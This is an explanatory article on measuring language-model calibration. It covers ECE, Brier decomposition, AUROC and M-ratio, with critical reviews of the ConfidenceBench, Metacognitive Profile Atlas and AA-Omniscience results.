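### When ECE is only a gap

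ECE equals the size of the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy if every group errs in the same direction. Otherwise, ECE is larger.

Real models state the same few high confidence figures repeatedly, so their answers come close to forming a single confidence group. Their expected calibration error (ECE) is then little more than mean confidence minus accuracy, and it rises directly as accuracy falls. For example, if model A states 95% confidence on every question in three benchmarks and its accuracy is below 95% on each, its ECE will be highest on the benchmark where its accuracy is lowest.

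| Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.35 |

Model A's confidence is the same on all three benchmarks. It looks perfectly calibrated on the first only because its accuracy there happens to match that confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE in this way when accuracy is high.

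If two models both state about 95% confidence in every answer, the less accurate one must have the higher ECE, as long as neither gets more than 95% right. The weaker model's worse calibration would then reflect only its lower accuracy. This would still matter to users, who would get more errors stated with high confidence from the weaker model, but it wouldn't show that the model is worse at judging its own answers.

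Faulty grading has the same effect as hard questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that an automatic grader had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's, because it failed on answers written as full sentences. Correcting the grading raised the four models' accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points and changed their ranking. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, grading that understates its accuracy by 13 points adds 0.13 to its ECE.

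A quick check is to compare a model's ECE with its overconfidence. If they are nearly equal, ECE adds almost nothing.

### Root-mean-square calibration error

**RMS calibration error = √(Σ *w* × (*c* − *q*)²)**

RMS calibration error squares each gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If one model is 10 points off in every group and another is 50 points off on a fifth of its answers and exact on the rest, both have an ECE of 0.10. The first model's RMS error is also 0.10, but the second's is √(0.2 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.22.

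Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, preferred squaring because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. Otherwise the RMS error has the same weaknesses as ECE, including giving model C a perfect score. It is never lower than ECE on the same groups, and some papers call both "ECE", so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

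### The Brier score and its three parts

**Brier score = the average of (*p* − *y*)²**

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers, where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Model A scores 0.05² = 0.0025 on each of its 80 right answers and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each of its 20 wrong ones, for an average of 0.1825. The score can be calculated without sorting answers into groups and, as Brier intended, it rewards stating one's actual confidence.

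The Brier score mixes several things together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra:

1. In a group where every answer has confidence *c*, the average score is *q*(*c* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*c*², which simplifies to *c*² − 2*cq* + *q*.
2. Adding and subtracting *q*² turns this into (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part comes from miscalibration. The second is what the group would score if its confidence were exactly right.
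3. Averaged over the groups, the second part equals *a*(1 − *a*) − Σ *w*(*q* − *a*)².

**Brier score = Σ *w*(*c* − *q*)² − Σ *w*(*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)**

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, not on any doubt the model expresses.

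| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Model C beats model B only because it gets more questions right. Model B's confidence figures improve its score by 0.04, and model C's don't improve its score at all. (The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. With wide bins, the three parts may not quite add up.)

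A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, because accuracy can easily outweigh calibration in the score. Hoessly shows that a forecast 10 percentage points from the true probability adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the score on average. If a perfectly calibrated model always states its accuracy as its confidence, its score rises from 0.09 to 0.16 when that accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

The score doesn't show the direction of errors either. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that were always 10 points too high had the same median score, 0.176, as forecasts that were 10 points too high or too low at random.

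### The fair baseline for a Brier score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For a model with accuracy *a*, the natural baseline is the score it would have got by stating a confidence of *a* for every answer. The share *a* of answers that are correct would then score (1 − *a*)² and the rest *a*², so the average is *a*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)*a*² = *a*(1 − *a*), which is the uncertainty term above. If a model scores below this baseline, its stated confidences give users more information than its average accuracy alone.

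ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compared every model with the random guesser's 0.1875. That is also *a*(1 − *a*), but for an accuracy of 25%, and it is the wrong yardstick for a model that knows more. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 50 scores 0.25, which looks worse than guessing, although it knows far more than the guesser and is just as honest about it. The baseline is highest at 50% accuracy and falls toward zero at either end.

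Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 on ConfidenceBench, slightly worse than the random guesser. But its accuracy was 67.3%, so we calculate its fair baseline as 0.673 × 0.327 = 0.220. Lower scores are better, so its confidence figures were informative.

Dividing the Brier score by the baseline and subtracting the result from 1 puts models with different accuracy on one scale. Forecasters call this a skill score. Model A gets 1 − 0.1825/0.16 = −0.14, model B gets 0.19 and model C gets zero. The order now matches how much each model's confidence figures add. But the scale becomes unstable when accuracy is very high, because the baseline is then tiny (0.0196 at 98% accuracy).

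If every question is equally hard for a model, no confidence figures could beat the baseline, so a skill score of zero doesn't always mean that the model is bad at judging its answers.

Raw Brier scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because the baseline score depends on accuracy. In Hoessly's example with simulated patients, perfect probability estimates for smoking had a median score of 0.168, while estimates for osteoporosis that were always 10 percentage points too high had a better score, 0.064, because few people have osteoporosis.

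Hoessly considers comparisons on the same dataset meaningful, but they need care with language models. Two weather forecasters predict the same rain, whereas two language models answering the same questions each predict whether their own answer is right. The outcomes therefore differ whenever one model is right and the other wrong, and the models' baselines differ even on a shared benchmark.

### AUROC

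**AUROC = the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, plus half the chance of a tie**

Model B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so model B's AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100 = 0.74. Every pair is a tie for models A and C, so both get 0.5.

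AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If all of model B's figures were 40 points lower, its AUROC would still be 0.74, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.40.

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off between answers to trust and answers to check, including many that nobody would use. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, four confidence scores all had an AUROC of 0.80, but the share of answers that could go out unchecked, with 95% of those answers correct, ranged from 9% to 23%.

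AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Adding trivial questions that a model answers correctly with full confidence raises its AUROC, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the rest. AUROCs from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Being good at a task may also make it easier for a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that AUROC can't separate this advantage from skill at judging one's own answers. They recommend a measure from psychology that is intended to separate the two.

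The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures performance on a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative.

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The hit rate is how often the model answers "positive" when the review is positive, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when the review is negative. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′, the difference between the two z values, of about 2.

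Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence figures actually seen. An ideal observer's confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer.

**M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′**

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence figures reflect all the information the model had to go on, and 0.6 means some of it was lost. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-option tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On one task, detecting whether a sentence was missing a "the", GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other two models, but the differences in M-ratio were inconclusive.

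Suppose that each question put to the invented models has two options, and that each model is equally accurate whichever option is correct. Model A's d′ is then 1.68 and model B's is 1.05. The confidence of models A and C never varies, so each has a meta-d′ and an M-ratio of 0. Model B's meta-d′ is about 2.08, so its M-ratio is about 2.

Model B's M-ratio is 2 because the measure assumes that all the questions are about equally hard. Model B knows most of the answers in one half and guesses on the other, and telling the two halves apart is easier than that assumption allows for. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that model B uses twice the information it has. Benchmarks usually mix easy and hard questions, so a high M-ratio on one may partly reflect that mix.

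The M-ratio also requires a choice between two options, which open-ended questions don't offer. Cacioli explains that if researchers calculate it anyway from a table of confidence and correctness, d′ and meta-d′ both come from that table, which pushes their ratio toward 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. Dai and Wang calculated their M-ratios this way and relied on them in recommending a scale from 0 to 20. Their finding that this scale lowered ECE doesn't depend on the M-ratio.

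Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory, the percentage by which knowing a model's confidence in an answer reduces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It works for any kind of question. It is zero for models A and C and 17% for model B. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure whether the confidence figures are too high or too low.

### Bins, small samples and few errors

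The number of bins changes ECE because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model states 92% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 right, then states 98% on another 50 and gets them all right. With ten bins, all 100 answers share a bin with mean confidence 95% and accuracy 90%, so ECE is 0.05. With twenty bins, the two sets fall into separate bins with gaps of 12 and 2 points, so ECE is 0.07.

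For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.102 with twenty. (They describe the largest change as about 13%, but the increase from 0.082 to 0.102 is 24%.) With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, ECE was 0.051. All three figures come from the same replies, so the twofold difference between the lowest and highest is due only to the choice of bins.

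Round numbers make this worse because they fall on the edges of bins. A confidence of exactly 90 may be counted with the 80s or the 90s, depending on the software. Since most models use only a couple of dozen different confidence values, a simple alternative is to give each value its own bin and merge the rare ones.

Small samples push ECE upward. Even if the true gap in a group is zero, chance will produce some gap, and ECE counts it as error whether accuracy lands above or below confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model like B answered 100 new questions, split evenly between its two confidence levels, its ECE would average about 0.045. With 10,000 questions, it would average less than 0.005.

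In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated model showed large calibration errors when measured on 200 examples with fifteen bins. They found that this overestimate is largest for perfectly calibrated models, so small samples obscure the advantage of a well-calibrated model.

The bias is smaller for a badly calibrated model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets from 771 questions about gender bias in language. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation across subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure is probably too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 questions overlap heavily.

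Accuracy also affects the bias, so a weaker model can look worse calibrated than a stronger one even when both are perfectly calibrated. Minderer and colleagues worked out the bias for the squared version of ECE and showed that above 50% accuracy it shrinks as accuracy rises. If one perfectly calibrated model always gives 90% confidence and another always gives 60%, then on 100 questions chance alone produces a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 3 points for the first and 4.9 points for the second.

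There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- **Use few bins for a small sample.** *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small relative to the number of answers.
- **Put equal numbers of answers in each bin.** Roelofs and colleagues found that this gave lower bias than bins of equal width. It works less well for stated confidence, because if 60% of the answers have a confidence of 100, equal bins must split identical figures arbitrarily.
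- **Let the data set the number of bins.** Roelofs and colleagues' "sweep" method keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy doesn't fall from one bin to the next.
- **Subtract the expected bias.** Roelofs and colleagues found that a "debiased" estimate worked better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models, and the sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones.

AUROC can also be unstable for very accurate models because it depends on only a few errors. A model that gets 98% of 200 questions right makes four errors. If the confidence of one wrong answer moved from below all the right answers to above them, AUROC would fall by 0.25. Reports should give the number of errors as well as the number of questions.

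### Putting an interval on a difference

If two models answer the same questions, the best approach is to compare them question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the method for any score that is an average over questions:

1. For each question, subtract one model's score from the other's.
2. Take the mean of these differences.
3. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, which gives the standard error.
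4. The 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The score on each question is (*p* − *y*)² for the Brier score and *p* − *y* for overconfidence, where *p* is the model's confidence in its answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Pairing two models' scores by question helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation.

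Models A and B differ by 0.0125 in Brier score. If they answered different sets of 100 questions, the interval for that difference would be about 0.0125 ± 0.080. If they answered the same 100 questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.0125 ± 0.061. Both intervals include zero, so we can't tell which model is better. Even if both models answered the same questions, we would need about 2,400 of them to tell.

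ECE and AUROC aren't averages over questions, so a confidence interval for the difference between two models needs a bootstrap. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and then recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions for Brier scores and includes only questions that both models answered.

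A bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a method that corrects for this bias in the squared version of ECE.

These intervals can still be too narrow, for three reasons:

- **The questions are related.** Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error on one such test three times as large. The remedy is to treat each passage as a unit. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) did so for the subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Of the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models, five or six were still too close to separate.
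- **Repeated runs are not new questions.** Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% on ConfidenceBench in each of three runs, so the published standard deviation is zero. But with only 200 questions, its accuracy still has a standard error of about three points. Average each question's scores over the runs first, and then calculate the interval.
- **The sample is small.** *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals like Miller's, which assume a bell curve, below a few hundred questions.

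### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model's confidence too high or too low overall? | Overconfidence | ECE, in case errors cancel |
| How far off is a typical confidence figure? | ECE | Overconfidence; number of bins and of answers |
| Are some confidence figures badly wrong? | RMS calibration error | Size of the groups with the largest gaps |
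| Do the figures tell users more than the model's average accuracy? | Brier score against *a*(1 − *a*) | Reliability and resolution separately |
| Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC | Number of errors; share of ties |
| Is the model good at judging its answers, given how good it is at the task? | M-ratio, for two-option tasks only | Whether the questions are about equally hard |
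| Is the difference between two models more than chance? | Paired interval | Whether the questions are related |

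## How calibration differs between models

Three comparisons published since November 2025 cover most of the well-known models, and each measures something different. ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, which combines accuracy and calibration. The Metacognitive Profile Atlas measures only discrimination, using AUROC. AA-Omniscience records whether models decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer, and doesn't collect confidence scores. Several models appear in more than one comparison, so readers can check whether models that do well on one measure also do well on another.

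### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
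- **High-precision maths**, where one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times, each time stating the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options.

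The table lists the models by Brier score. From the published figures we calculated each model's fair baseline, *a*(1 − *a*), and its skill score, which is above zero if the model's Brier score is lower than that baseline. GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are the same model run with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Baseline | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
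| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 | 0.096 |
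| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 | 0.344 |

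Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for first place, but for different reasons. Gemini got more questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 even if its confidence figures had not distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Opus would have scored worse under the same condition, but it made up the difference with more informative confidence figures.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated. The Brier scores can't support this, because they differ only after the third decimal place. A smoothed version of ECE supports it better, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini.

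Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, but only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse than its own baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat their baselines, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and the high ones had little to do with whether the answer was right.

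#### Does the larger model do better?

In all five pairs of models from the same generation of Claude or Gemini, the larger model had the lower Brier score, partly because it was more accurate. The smaller model had the better ECE in two of those pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's models fit the pattern less well. GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than full-size GPT-5 set to low reasoning, and Nano, the smallest of them, also beat Claude Opus 4.5.

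Nano gave no usable answer to 112 of its 600 prompts. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say they scored such replies as random answers with 25% confidence, but the published accuracies can't have come from that rule. If all 600 prompts counted, each accuracy would be a whole number out of 600. GPT-5 Low's 74.9% can't be, because 449 right answers would give 74.8% and 450 would give 75.0%. GPT-5 Standard, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have impossible figures. All five of these models sometimes refused, while every model that never refused has a possible figure, so the table seems to leave refusals out.

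If the Brier scores also exclude refusals, counting Nano's 112 refusals at 0.1875 each raises its score from 0.133 to 0.143. That is still better than Opus 4.5's 0.149, but the gap is much smaller than the standard deviation between Nano's runs (0.021), so we can't tell which model is better. With only 200 questions, we can't rank most neighbouring models in the table either.

#### The direction of the errors, and one human

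Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

The unknowable questions shifted most of the good models toward underconfidence. The models gave 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but were right far more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as harmless miscalibration. It may also mean that some answers were guessable. A model with no information about a particular kiosk may still have learned which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid, and hand-written answer options can hint at the correct one.

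A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 on the same questions, level with the two best models. However, this person's published accuracies are inconsistent. Those for the four kinds of question were 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which average 66%, but the reported overall accuracy is 70.5%, an unexplained difference of nine questions. With this discrepancy and only one volunteer, the result is weak evidence of how people in general compare with models.

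### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

A larger comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), measures only whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. Each model, run at temperature zero, stated an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The selection below includes accuracies we calculated from the published error counts.

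| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 74 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-120B (518 answers only) | 89.6% | 54 | 0.800 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 88.1% | 179 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.9% | 91 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 127 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 69 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 73 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.3% | 86 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.9% | 245 | 0.651 |
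| GPT-5.4 | 89.5% | 157 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 65.3% | 520 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6% | 321 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 917 | 0.498 |

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well their confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was about as accurate as the company's commercial GPT-5.4, but its confidence distinguished its correct answers from its errors much better. The gap of 0.144 in AUROC is more than five times its standard error by our estimate, so it isn't chance. It may still depend on the set-up, because the prompt didn't ask models to reason first, which could favour models that do so anyway.

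Anthropic's eight models had the highest average of any family, 0.777, and the most consistent results, ranging from 0.708 to 0.806. The five Gemma models averaged 0.573.

Small gaps in the AUROC ranking mean little. Opus 4.6 made only 74 errors, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.02, and the next three Claude models are within one standard error of its score. Rerunning the same test can change a model's AUROC by more than that. Cacioli retested Zhipu's GLM-5 after three months with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 questions common to both runs, GLM-5 had the same result, right or wrong, 98.5% of the time, yet its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

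Individual models' results by subject are even less reliable. Averaged over all 33 models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750), and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). This average pattern held when Cacioli resampled the questions, but individual models' patterns were unstable. A model's six subject results had a typical correlation of only 0.16 between two random halves of the questions.

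A result for a single subject can be less certain than its 95% interval suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC on natural science was 0.485, with a narrow interval of 0.470 to 0.497. But the model made only seven errors there, and the figures imply that all seven had its top confidence. The interval is narrow because resampling seven identical errors in a bootstrap produces no variation among them. If just one of those errors had had low confidence, the AUROC would have been about 0.07 higher, well outside the interval.

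#### The 980 missing confidence figures

In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B's confidence varied more than any other model's, but its AUROC was only 0.530. Cacioli described this as a distinct kind of failure. Because the much smaller GPT-oss-20B did well, he also inferred that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

Both conclusions came from a software fault. When the program that read the replies found no confidence figure, it filled in 50. It did this for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies, but for only five replies from all the other models combined. The fault is visible in the raw replies, where GPT-oss-120B never wrote 50 itself. Without the filled-in values, GPT-oss-120B's AUROC is 0.800. Cacioli published a corrected version and withdrew both conclusions.

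The error counts show how the default values pushed the result so close to chance. Assume that 50 was lower than any confidence the model really stated. By our calculation:

- In 42% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both had the default value, so they tied.
- In 46% of the pairs, one answer had the default value and the other a real one. The right answer had the higher figure in about half of these, because figures were missing about as often for right answers as for wrong ones.
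- Only 12% of the pairs compared two real figures, and there the right answer came out ahead 80% of the time.

The weighted average is 0.53, the figure in the first version.

The corrected 0.800 covers only the 518 usable replies, which aren't a random sample because the share of missing figures ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. GPT-oss-20B's 0.793 covers all 1,500 questions, so it is better evidence that OpenAI's open models did well.

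#### Better monitoring or fewer errors

A new model's AUROC can rise because it gives lower confidence to its wrong answers, or because it correctly answers questions that its predecessor got wrong with high confidence. Cacioli separated these two causes by taking the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and examining how its successor handled them.

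| Older and newer model | Questions | Newly right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |

Gemma's AUROC rose the most, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 to 0.771 for Gemma 4, almost entirely because the newer model made fewer mistakes. On questions that Gemma 3 got right and Gemma 4 got wrong, Gemma 4's average confidence was still 90.8. Someone relying on its confidence figures would see fewer errors but get little warning of those that remain.

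On questions that both models got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 81.2 for Opus 4.5. Some fall is expected when questions are chosen because the older model was confident about them, but Cacioli chose questions in the same way to compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and found no fall. He interprets the drop from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 as better monitoring. However, confidence fell by about as much, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right. Opus 4.5 seems to be less confident on hard questions in general, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising which of its answers are wrong.

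#### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a different test, in which they answered 524 questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.00.

Some models did well on one test and poorly on the other. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so its withdrawals were useless as a warning of errors, but its stated confidence on MMLU was among the more informative. Three Gemma 3 models passed Cacioli's validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The tests differed in both their questions and how they measured confidence, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement. A ranking from one kind of test can't replace a ranking from the other.

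### When the less accurate model has the more useful confidence

In his signal-detection study, Cacioli compared four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters using token probabilities. Each model answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set based on real web searches. The information columns give his measure of how informative each model's confidence was, from 0 to 1.

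| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-following | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least. Earlier versions of the study reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and how informative a model's confidence was. Much of that relationship came from the faulty grading described above, which had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points. With corrected grades, the rank correlation is −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, and Cacioli no longer claims that the two are linked. His figures show that Mistral's confidence is less informative than Gemma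 2's on Natural Questions, although he still writes that Gemma 2's is the least informative on both datasets.

The differences matter to anyone who uses only a model's most confident answers. On TriviaQA, keeping the more confident half of the answers raises the instruction-following Llama's accuracy from 58.4% to 82.8% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma is the better choice if every answer must be used, and Llama is better if the less confident half can be handled another way.

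Results from four small models can't establish a rule about larger ones. The grading is also still imperfect, since a manual check found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected grader rejected were right.

### AA-Omniscience

The third comparison tests whether models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions without search or other tools. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software, and need short, exact answers. The prompt told models to say so if they didn't know, because that was better than a wrong answer. A separate language model then graded each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

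The benchmark has two main scores besides accuracy:

**Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)**

**Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions**

"Hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. It measures how often a model guesses when it would have done better to decline, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

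The two can be very different. The next table shows wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined, which we calculated from the published figures. The first four models are from the original study.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
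| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| MiniCPM5-2B (September 2026) | 8% | 20% | 22% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (current version) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.1 led the original index with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, meaning the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. These results would overstate error rates on everyday questions, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for leading models.

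Larger models knew more but weren't consistently better at declining to answer when they didn't know. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that three Anthropic models had the lowest hallucination rates, and that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest of the three.

#### Why some tiny models have very low rates

MiniCPM5-2B, an open model with 2.6 billion parameters, has a lower hallucination rate than any of the four models from the original study because it often declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempts only 29% of the questions, and about seven in ten of the answers it does give are wrong.

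Its smaller relative, MiniCPM5-1B, goes further. It declines the vast majority of questions and scores −1 on the index, while models of similar size that usually guess score between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). It had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

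A program that declined every question would do better still, with a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that this would have placed it fourth of 36 in 2025, but no model then attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. The problem is no longer hypothetical, and it also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Under the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5% of the total score depends on a low hallucination rate, separately from accuracy, so a model that answered nothing would get the full 5%.

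Very knowledgeable models have the opposite problem. Suppose two models are equally well calibrated, and each answers only when its confidence is 90%.

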